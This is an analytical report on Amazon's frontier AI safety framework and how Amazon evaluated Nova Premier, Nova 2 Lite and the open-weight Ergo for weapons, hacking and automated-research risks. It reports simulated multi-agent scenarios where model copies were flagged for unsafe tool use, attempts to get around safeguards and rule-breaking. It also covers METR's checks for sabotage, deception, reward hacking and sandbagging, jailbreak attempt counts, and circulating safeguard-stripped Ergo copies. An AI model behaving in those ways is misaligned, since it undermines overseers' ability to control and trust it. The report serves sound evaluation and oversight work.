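6. Amazon publishes information about the evaluation in connection with the launch, for example in a service card, its public summary of a model's uses and limits.

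The framework is not quite consistent about which models need a safeguards evaluation. In the mitigations section, Amazon describes this evaluation as a check on models that have crossed a threshold, but in the governance section, the company promises both evaluations for every frontier model. Under the narrower reading, Amazon would not have to test the filters on models below the thresholds, which will presumably be most of them.

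Amazon also makes the release decision itself. It uses outside red-teamers, but no outside body has to agree. One of the three people who receive the warning is the executive whose team built the model and presumably wants to launch it. The chief security officer and the lawyers provide some counterweight, though Amazon doesn't explain what happens if they disagree.

The framework restricts only public deployment. Amazon does not commit to stop training a model that crosses a threshold, or to stop using it internally. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve companies' policies, including Amazon's, and conditions for halting development in eight, not including Amazon's.

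This gap is tolerable for weapons and hacking, since most would-be attackers need access to the model, and the promised security measures are meant to prevent theft. It is much harder to justify for automated AI research, because a company with a model that could build its successors would use it internally, possibly for months before any public release.

### SaferAI's assessment

In December 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, compared all twelve policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). It scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Amazon scored 18%, equal to the median. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

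| Dimension | Amazon | Median | Best practice of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 11% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 16% | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 23% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 22% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 51% |

The last column gives the score of an imaginary company that adopted the strongest commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

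Several of SaferAI's findings about the industry fit Amazon's framework. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks. Amazon promises to work with governments and other companies on possible new threats, but it sets out no procedure for finding them. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and Amazon gives no probability or scale of harm for any of its thresholds.

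Amazon did slightly better than the median on treatment and governance. It lists the safeguards it already uses, names the people who receive a warning and promises to publish. But it doesn't specify which safeguards it would add at a threshold or how well they would have to work. It also doesn't provide for an independent risk officer or audit of its decisions. Only Anthropic documented a position similar to a risk officer.

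Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored written commitments, which a company may exceed or fall short of, that they held a young field to the standards of industries with decades of practice, and that scoring involves judgement. Amazon's 18% is therefore a poor measure of how safe its models are. These limitations don't explain the gap between 18% and 51%, though, because other AI companies had already made the commitments behind the higher figure.

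### Revisions and the law

Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year, so the first review was due in February 2026. Amazon does not appear to have published a revised version. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, shows updates for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI but none for Amazon. Amazon may have reviewed the text and changed nothing, which would keep the promise, since it committed to update the framework only "as necessary". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but judged that these still had "weak teeth".

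California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, turns such policies into legal duties for some companies. The main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025) requires these developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. They can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

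Amazon easily passes the revenue test, but it has not disclosed enough to settle the computing test. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token. Ergo uses 55 billion parameters at a time, so it would reach the California line at about 300 trillion tokens:

10²⁶ / (6 × 55 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴

That is a very large amount of training data, so Ergo may well fall below the threshold, although later training stages add to the total. If any Amazon model crosses it, the February 2025 framework probably does not satisfy SB 53, which also requires a company to describe how it manages risks from internal use. Anthropic published a separate document for the law in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). Amazon does not appear to have published one.

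The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ergo would reach that at about 30 trillion tokens. Developers of such models can show that they meet their obligations by following the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Amazon has signed. The code requires signatories to give the Commission's AI Office a framework with measurable risk tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached. Amazon would struggle to show that "material uplift" is measurable without putting a number on it.

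### Nova 2 Lite

Amazon has applied the framework to at least one model since Premier. In January 2026, eight weeks after releasing Nova 2 Lite, it published its full evaluation of the model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the model was below all three thresholds.

The weapons evaluation of Nova 2 Lite shows how much the framework depends on judgement. The model scored 29% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, compared with an average of 22.1% for expert virologists with internet access. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, then ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants. It found a "meaningful performance uplift" for radiological weapons, because the model improved the scientific and technical parts of attack plans, but still placed the model below the overall threshold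 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Amazon did not publish the size of the uplift or explain why it was meaningful but not material. The conclusion may be right, since a better plan does not necessarily produce a working weapon, but outsiders cannot check it.

To its credit, Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for radiological topics, even though the model had not crossed the threshold. But Krishna and colleagues also wrote that the results for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons confirmed "the effectiveness of our existing safety systems", which suggests that participants used the model with its safeguards on. If so, the study tested those safeguards and could have missed part of what the model can do without them, which a maximal capability evaluation is supposed to measure.

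In Amazon's cyber tests, Nova 2 Lite solved six of 40 hacking challenges (15%) when given step-by-step guidance, compared with three for Nova Pro. The gains came mostly on easy problems. Amazon's testers also tried the model on realistic computer networks, first on its own, then with extra context and finally with a person helping. The only improvement they saw was a marginal one in cloud security.

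On automated research, Krishna and colleagues described three engineering tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Nova 2 Lite failed to repair a damaged model because it copied in weights of the wrong size. It sped up a training program by trial and error. In the last task, it designed a network but did not train it. These results clearly suggest that it was far from able to replace researchers, although the evaluation does not include an overall RE-Bench score.

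METR agreed that the model was below the automated research threshold. It based this mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied, and on information that helped it rule out severe underestimation of the model's abilities. It also asked about the delay between internal use and public release, which the framework does not cover. Krishna and colleagues' claim that external reviewers agreed the model was safe for public release is too broad. The METR statement they printed covers automated research and does not address weapons, hacking or release as a whole.

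Amazon said it would publish reports on other Nova 2 models when they became generally available. But some customers could apparently use the preview of Nova 2 Pro before Amazon had published a report on it.

### Ergo and open weights

Amazon could address the radiological finding with filters because it runs Nova 2 Lite on its own servers. Someone who downloads Ergo bypasses those servers and their filters. The table lists the framework's safeguards and how downloading a model affects each one.

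| Safeguard | After a download |
|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from training data | Still helps, but the user can train the model on the missing material |
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Still helps until the user trains the refusals away |
| Training the model to resist harmful fine-tuning | Slows the user down, but Amazon cannot limit the number of attempts |
| Filtering prompts and answers | Gone, unless the user installs a filter |
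| Responding to reported incidents | Amazon can fix later versions but cannot recall copies |

In the framework, Amazon treats stolen weights as a danger because a thief could remove the model's protections. Releasing the weights openly lets anyone do the same. Such a release is consistent with the framework only if the model is below every threshold without any filters, so the maximal capability evaluation has to be right.

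Amazon relies partly on Ergo's licence, which forbids users from deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German article published the day after the release, reported that versions with the safeguards bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face. Using them breaks the licence, but that is unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime.

Ergo's size is a better obstacle. The smallest official version is 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight current data-centre processors, depending on the type. Criminals could still rent such hardware or use a company that hosts the model for others. The licence lets companies with total revenue below $20 million a year host it this way without a separate contract.

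By early December 2026, Amazon did not appear to have published an evaluation of Ergo like the one for Nova 2 Lite. It may still publish one, as it did for Nova 2 Lite after eight weeks. If later testing showed that Ergo gave dangerous help with hacking, Amazon could add filters on Bedrock and withdraw the download, but the copies people already had would keep working.

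## How Amazon tested Premier and concluded it was safe to release

Amazon concluded that Premier was below all three Critical Capability Thresholds and therefore safe to release. It published the evidence in two documents. The model card, released with Premier on 30 April 2025, lists the tests and Amazon's conclusion in each area, but no scores. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi et al., 2025), published on 7 July, includes many of the scores. Its seven authors all worked on responsible AI for Nova at Amazon.

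The published evidence is strongest for automated AI research, weaker for hacking and weakest for weapons.

### Ordinary red teaming

Amazon also tested Premier for harms outside the framework, such as hate speech and political misinformation. The model card lists testing by Amazon's own red team, an automated system that generated attacks in several languages, and two outside firms, ActiveFence and Innodata. Three specialist partners tested for risks related to weapons. The Gomes Group looked for weaknesses involving chemical synonyms, Nemesys Insights explored attacks on nuclear facilities, and Deloitte tested the model for knowledge that could help someone develop biological weapons. Amazon published no results from these three partners.

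Amazon published two comparisons with rival models in a blog post of 29 May 2025, *Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier's safety*. The company PRISM Eval counted how many increasingly sophisticated attempts it took to get harmful content out of each model. The average was 43 for Premier, 52 for Pro, 37.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 9.9 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. ActiveFence reported a flag rate of 12.0% for Premier, 20.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22.4% for GPT-4.1.

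In these tests, Premier was harder to misuse than its rivals but easier to misuse than Pro. The tests measured how well it resisted harmful requests, but the thresholds concern what a person could achieve with the model's help, which requires different evidence.

### Weapons knowledge and laboratory procedure

Amazon's automated tests covered hazardous knowledge and laboratory work. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The virology scores and all Nova 2 Lite scores come from Krishna and colleagues' January 2026 report on Nova 2 Lite.

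| Test | Task | Pro | Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 82 | 84 | 82 |
| WMDP-Chem | 408 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry | 63 | 66 | 71 |
| ProtocolQA | 108 laboratory procedures, each with an error to correct | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| BioLP-Bench | 800 open-ended questions on errors in 11 laboratory protocols | 10 | 23 | 24 |
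| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting difficult virology experiments | 15 | 30 | 29 |

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Its developers removed sensitive information before publishing it, so a high score shows knowledge of related science, which is much less than knowing how to make a weapon. Krishna and colleagues called Premier's gains over Pro on the two WMDP tests "modest but reliable". The gains are not reliable by the margin-of-error formula that Amazon used for Premier's general benchmarks. Premier led by 2 points in biology and 3 in chemistry, but the margins for those gaps are 2.9 and 6.6 points, so both leads could be due to chance.

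The evidence for gains in laboratory procedure is stronger. Premier's 14-point lead on ProtocolQA just exceeds the 13-point margin of error. Its 13-point lead on BioLP-Bench far exceeds the calculated margin of 3.6 points, although the true margin is probably larger because so many questions share the same 11 protocols. These gains also matter more, because a novice can look up facts but usually needs experience to work out why an experiment failed.

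The virology result is the most worrying of the five. Like Nova 2 Lite, Premier outscored the expert virologists, who average 22.1%. This weakens any argument that Premier lacked expert-level knowledge, though it doesn't make Premier a substitute for a virologist, since the test contains written problems and real laboratory work also takes equipment, materials and manual skill. The result was missing from the July paper, so nobody outside Amazon could consider it when the company first published its case.

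Amazon also never stated what score on any test would have caused concern, although Krishna and colleagues wrote that results from the benchmarks and human tests helped define each threshold.

### What Nemesys found

Nemesys Insights, which later ran the large study of Nova 2 Lite, carried out the human evaluation. It chose 120 prompts as indicators of uplift, 60 on synthetic biology and 60 on microbiology and delivery systems, and excluded any that appeared word for word in WMDP. Three experts scored Premier's responses blind, from 0 to 10, for accuracy, completeness and safety risk.

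Premier refused 17% of the prompts outright, partly deflected 18% and directly answered the other 65% (78 prompts). The direct answers averaged 8.7 for accuracy, 6.6 for completeness and 4.2 for risk, where lower is safer. Premier directly answered 44 prompts that the experts had marked as ones it should definitely not answer.

Krishna and colleagues called this a 61% false-negative rate but did not give the denominator. The figure would fit if the experts had marked 72 of the 120 prompts this way, since 44 of 72 is 61%. In that case, Premier directly answered about three in five of the questions it most needed to refuse. The denominator cannot be the 78 direct answers, because 44 of 78 is 56%.

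This seems to conflict with PRISM Eval's result. The difference is likely due partly to PRISM Eval averaging over many kinds of harm, including hate speech and defamation, where requests are often plainly abusive. A technical question about microbiology can look like ordinary research, which makes it harder for a filter to catch. Amazon did not report whether it strengthened Premier's filters after the Nemesys study, as it later did for Nova 2 Lite.

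Nemesys concluded that Premier "routinely" showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold. To build a weapon, a novice would need accurate answers, but also a complete plan, the right materials and the skill to carry out the plan. That reasoning is sound, but the study did not test whether Premier could help with the plan, materials or skill.

The Nemesys evaluation also had no comparison group, so it was not an uplift study as Amazon's framework defines one. Nemesys had experts grade the model's answers, and Krishna and colleagues did not report having novices attempt tasks with or without the model. An accuracy score of 8.7 doesn't show how much of the same information a novice could have found with a search engine. Amazon nevertheless wrote in both documents that it had used uplift studies.

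The human evaluation covered only biology, although the threshold covers four kinds of weapon. For chemical weapons, the only published results on Premier's knowledge are from automated tests, and there is even less published evidence for radiological and nuclear weapons.

In Amazon's defence, Krishna and colleagues described the study as limited and exploratory and promised more rigorous ones. Amazon later ran a more rigorous study on Nova 2 Lite, in which Nemesys found radiological uplift. This casts some doubt on the conclusion about Premier. The two models scored similarly on the five tests above, so a similar study might well have found some radiological uplift from Premier too. The comparison is only suggestive, because Nova 2 Lite can reason at length before answering, which may have made it more useful for planning.

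Outside evidence supports Amazon's conclusion about biology. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a controlled trial by the research organisation Active Site. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 participants attempted laboratory tasks that modelled part of the work of producing a virus. Some used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with the safety classifiers off, and others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

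If leading models of mid-2025 gave novices no clear advantage in a laboratory, Premier probably gave them none either. But judging by group sizes that fit these percentages, only about four people finished in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate uplift. It also did not cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### Hacking

Amazon tested Premier's knowledge of computer security with several public question sets. Premier did clearly better than Pro on these and answered about 81% correctly, according to figures Amazon gave Stanford CRFM. It did no better than Pro on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which the model has to break into a small practice system or decode a message to recover hidden text.

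The July paper shows the Cybench result only as a chart, but Krishna and colleagues gave the figures in the Nova 2 Lite report. Premier and Pro each solved one of the 40 puzzles (2.5%) without guidance and three (7.5%) with it. With so few solved, the test could not have detected a small improvement, but Premier was clearly poor at this work under Amazon's test conditions.

Krishna and colleagues described six of Premier's attempts. Premier solved one, a simple puzzle that needed only standard tools. In another, it outlined a workable attack, but a content filter stopped it before it wrote the final code. In the other four, it identified a sensible approach but did not complete it. The researchers attributed several of these failures to caution that Premier learned in training. For the cryptographic puzzles, they thought this explanation was more likely than "a gap in technical knowledge".

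This explanation undermines the conclusion it was meant to support. If caution kept Premier from solving puzzles it could have solved, its low score understates its ability, and an attacker who bypassed that caution might get much more from it.

The simpler explanation is that Premier wasn't good enough to solve the puzzles. Models often describe a correct plan and then fail at the details, and Premier also trailed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by about 20 points at repairing ordinary software, where caution has little effect. Amazon's conclusion is therefore more convincing than its explanation of the failures. Amazon could have settled which explanation was right by rerunning the puzzles with the filters off, using a version of Premier that it had not trained to refuse.

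Amazon's internal security teams did the human testing. They tried to get Premier to help write malware that would escape detection and to find serious flaws, since fixed, in old versions of open-source software. Krishna and colleagues reported that Premier deflected the malicious requests or filters blocked them when the conversation turned to advanced techniques. They did not give the number of attempts or the share that succeeded.

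They also did not report whether Premier found any of the software flaws. This is a serious omission because the cyber threshold is about discovering and exploiting new, high-value flaws. The result they reported concerns guardrails, so it belongs in a safeguards evaluation. As far as the two documents show, no outside organisation reviewed this part of the work.

In a controlled study of hacking, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, RAND gave AI tools to half of the participants and compared them with control groups at several skill levels. The study tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and stronger models, including GPT-5. Across three complete attacks, the uplift was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. This makes it unlikely that Premier would have given a moderately skilled attacker a large advantage. However, a model that gives little help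 with a complete attack could still help someone find a new flaw.

### Automated AI research

For AI research, Amazon used RE-Bench, as it later did for Nova 2 Lite. Krishna and colleagues described Premier's attempts at the same three engineering tasks:

- **Repairing a damaged model.** Premier worked out the model's hidden structure from error messages, correcting its guess from 12 layers to 13. It then submitted a repaired version that crashed during scoring.
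- **Speeding up a training program.** The program had to run faster on four processors without changing the result. Premier identified sensible settings to change, but it also caused new errors, and the paper gives no final speed or score.
- **Rebuilding a language model from a short list of permitted operations.** Premier got the new version to run after several failures. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicted missing text, was about 7.84.

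On the usual scale, a loss of 7.84 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among roughly 2,500 equally likely tokens (e^7.84). Krishna and colleagues wrote that the loss was consistent with the original model. Premier had therefore followed the rules and produced something that worked, but it had not made the model good.

By Amazon's account, METR examined the full transcripts of six RE-Bench tasks and rescored the solutions by hand after removing errors caused by the surrounding software. It found that every solution either did not work or fell well short of the reference version. It saw no sign that refusals made Premier look less capable than it was, and thought more runs would almost certainly confirm the result.

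This is the best-supported part of Amazon's case. The threshold requires a model to replace human researchers entirely, and Premier could not reliably finish separate engineering tasks with clear goals. That gap is so large that small errors in the testing are very unlikely to change the conclusion. Amazon did not publish its RE-Bench scores, but METR's finding makes a misleading average unlikely.

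### The simulated scenarios

Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of a model worked together or competed on a research goal. For each simulation, a separate AI system wrote a new scenario in a field such as cybersecurity or data science and gave the copies roles and tools. Other AI models scored the copies' behaviour from −2 (clearly unsafe) to +2 (clearly safe), looking for unsafe use of tools, attempts to get around safeguards and disregard for the rules of the scenario.

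The judges flagged Premier in 56% of scenarios and Pro in 33%. They flagged 32.2% of Premier's individual copies and 17.4% of Pro's. The 23-point difference in the scenario rates is too large to be due to chance in which scenarios came up, since the margin of error is about 13 points.

Krishna and colleagues attributed the increase to Premier's greater ability, which allowed more complex behaviour, and said that on review none of this behaviour crossed a critical threshold. That is probably true but not very reassuring, because a model could break the rules in every scenario and still be unable to automate AI research. The flags are better evidence of how Premier behaved under pressure, and by that measure it did worse than Pro. It is difficult to judge how much worse, because Amazon published no examples and did not separate serious breaches from trivial ones.

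METR read the scenario evidence more favourably. It looked for early signs of sabotage, strategic deception and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating on the task) and found none. But Amazon's filters were running during these trials, so METR advised repeating some with the safeguards off to help rule out sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability. Amazon does not appear to have published the results of any such repeat.

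According to Amazon, METR concluded that Premier had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research. METR judged that better prompts or modest fine-tuning would be unlikely to change this, and recommended testing again as the model changed.

### How independent the reviewers were

Krishna and colleagues called Nemesys and METR "independent auditors" and wrote that external reviewers agreed Premier was safe for public release. As with Nova 2 Lite, that claim is too broad, because the reported verdicts cover only AI research (METR) and biological weapons (Nemesys). Outside review of two of the three areas still makes Amazon's case stronger than a purely internal review would.

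METR describes its role only briefly, listing Amazon on its website among five companies with which it has worked "to pilot frontier risk assessments". It does not appear to have published its own report on Premier, so its findings are available only in Amazon's paraphrase. For Nova 2 Lite, however, Amazon published a statement in METR's own words.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists evaluations of models from six other developers and does not mention Premier. The omission means little, because the report covers June to August and METR had already reviewed Premier by its April launch. In a 2024 Alignment Forum post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its earlier work with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal arrangements. The post is not about Amazon, but it suggests that "auditor" may be too strong a word for METR's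 role in reviewing Premier.

Amazon and METR also give conflicting accounts of whether Amazon paid METR. Amazon told Stanford CRFM that it contracts and pays its external evaluators, and it named METR among them. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses substantial free access to their models. Amazon may have included METR in a list of mostly paid contractors. Stanford CRFM gave Amazon no credit on this item because Amazon had not disclosed the terms of the reviews, such as who controlled publication of the results.

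### Whether Premier's safety depends on its filters

Krishna and colleagues placed Premier below the thresholds, but also called it safe "under the current mitigation stack", meaning its trained refusals, content filters and monitoring. This mixes two possible defenses of the release. One is that Premier lacked dangerous abilities, in which case the filters hardly matter for the thresholds. The other is that the filters kept people from using those abilities.

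The evidence does not fully support either the argument that Premier lacked dangerous capabilities or the argument that its safeguards made it safe. Filters or refusals affected some of the hacking puzzles, the malware tests and METR's scenarios, so these results may understate Premier's ability. If Premier's safety depended on its filters, its direct answers to 44 prompts that it should have refused are a substantial failure. Amazon did not report which results came from maximal capability evaluations and which came from safeguards evaluations.

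Amazon's best reply is that several kinds of test agree. This is persuasive for AI research, where METR checked the solutions and found them poor. It is less persuasive for hacking, because the puzzles and the human tests shared a weakness that could have lowered all the scores. For weapons, the tests do not really agree. Premier improved clearly at laboratory procedure, beat expert virologists on a written test and accurately answered most of Nemesys's questions.

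### Stronger models were already on sale

Amazon can also point out that Premier was weaker than models its customers could already use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 beat it on most general benchmarks, and PRISM Eval found it much easier to get harmful content from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Premier. Someone looking for help with an attack therefore had little reason to wait for Premier. Together with the trials by Active Site and RAND, this comparison supports the release better than most of what Amazon published about Premier itself.

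This argument is limited, though, because general benchmarks do not measure knowledge of weapons, and Amazon published no comparison with rival models on any of its tests for the three thresholds. The argument also supports only the claim that releasing Premier added little to the danger that already existed. And if rival models count as existing tools, which the framework leaves open, a company could justify each release by pointing to the previous one, even as the models became more dangerous.
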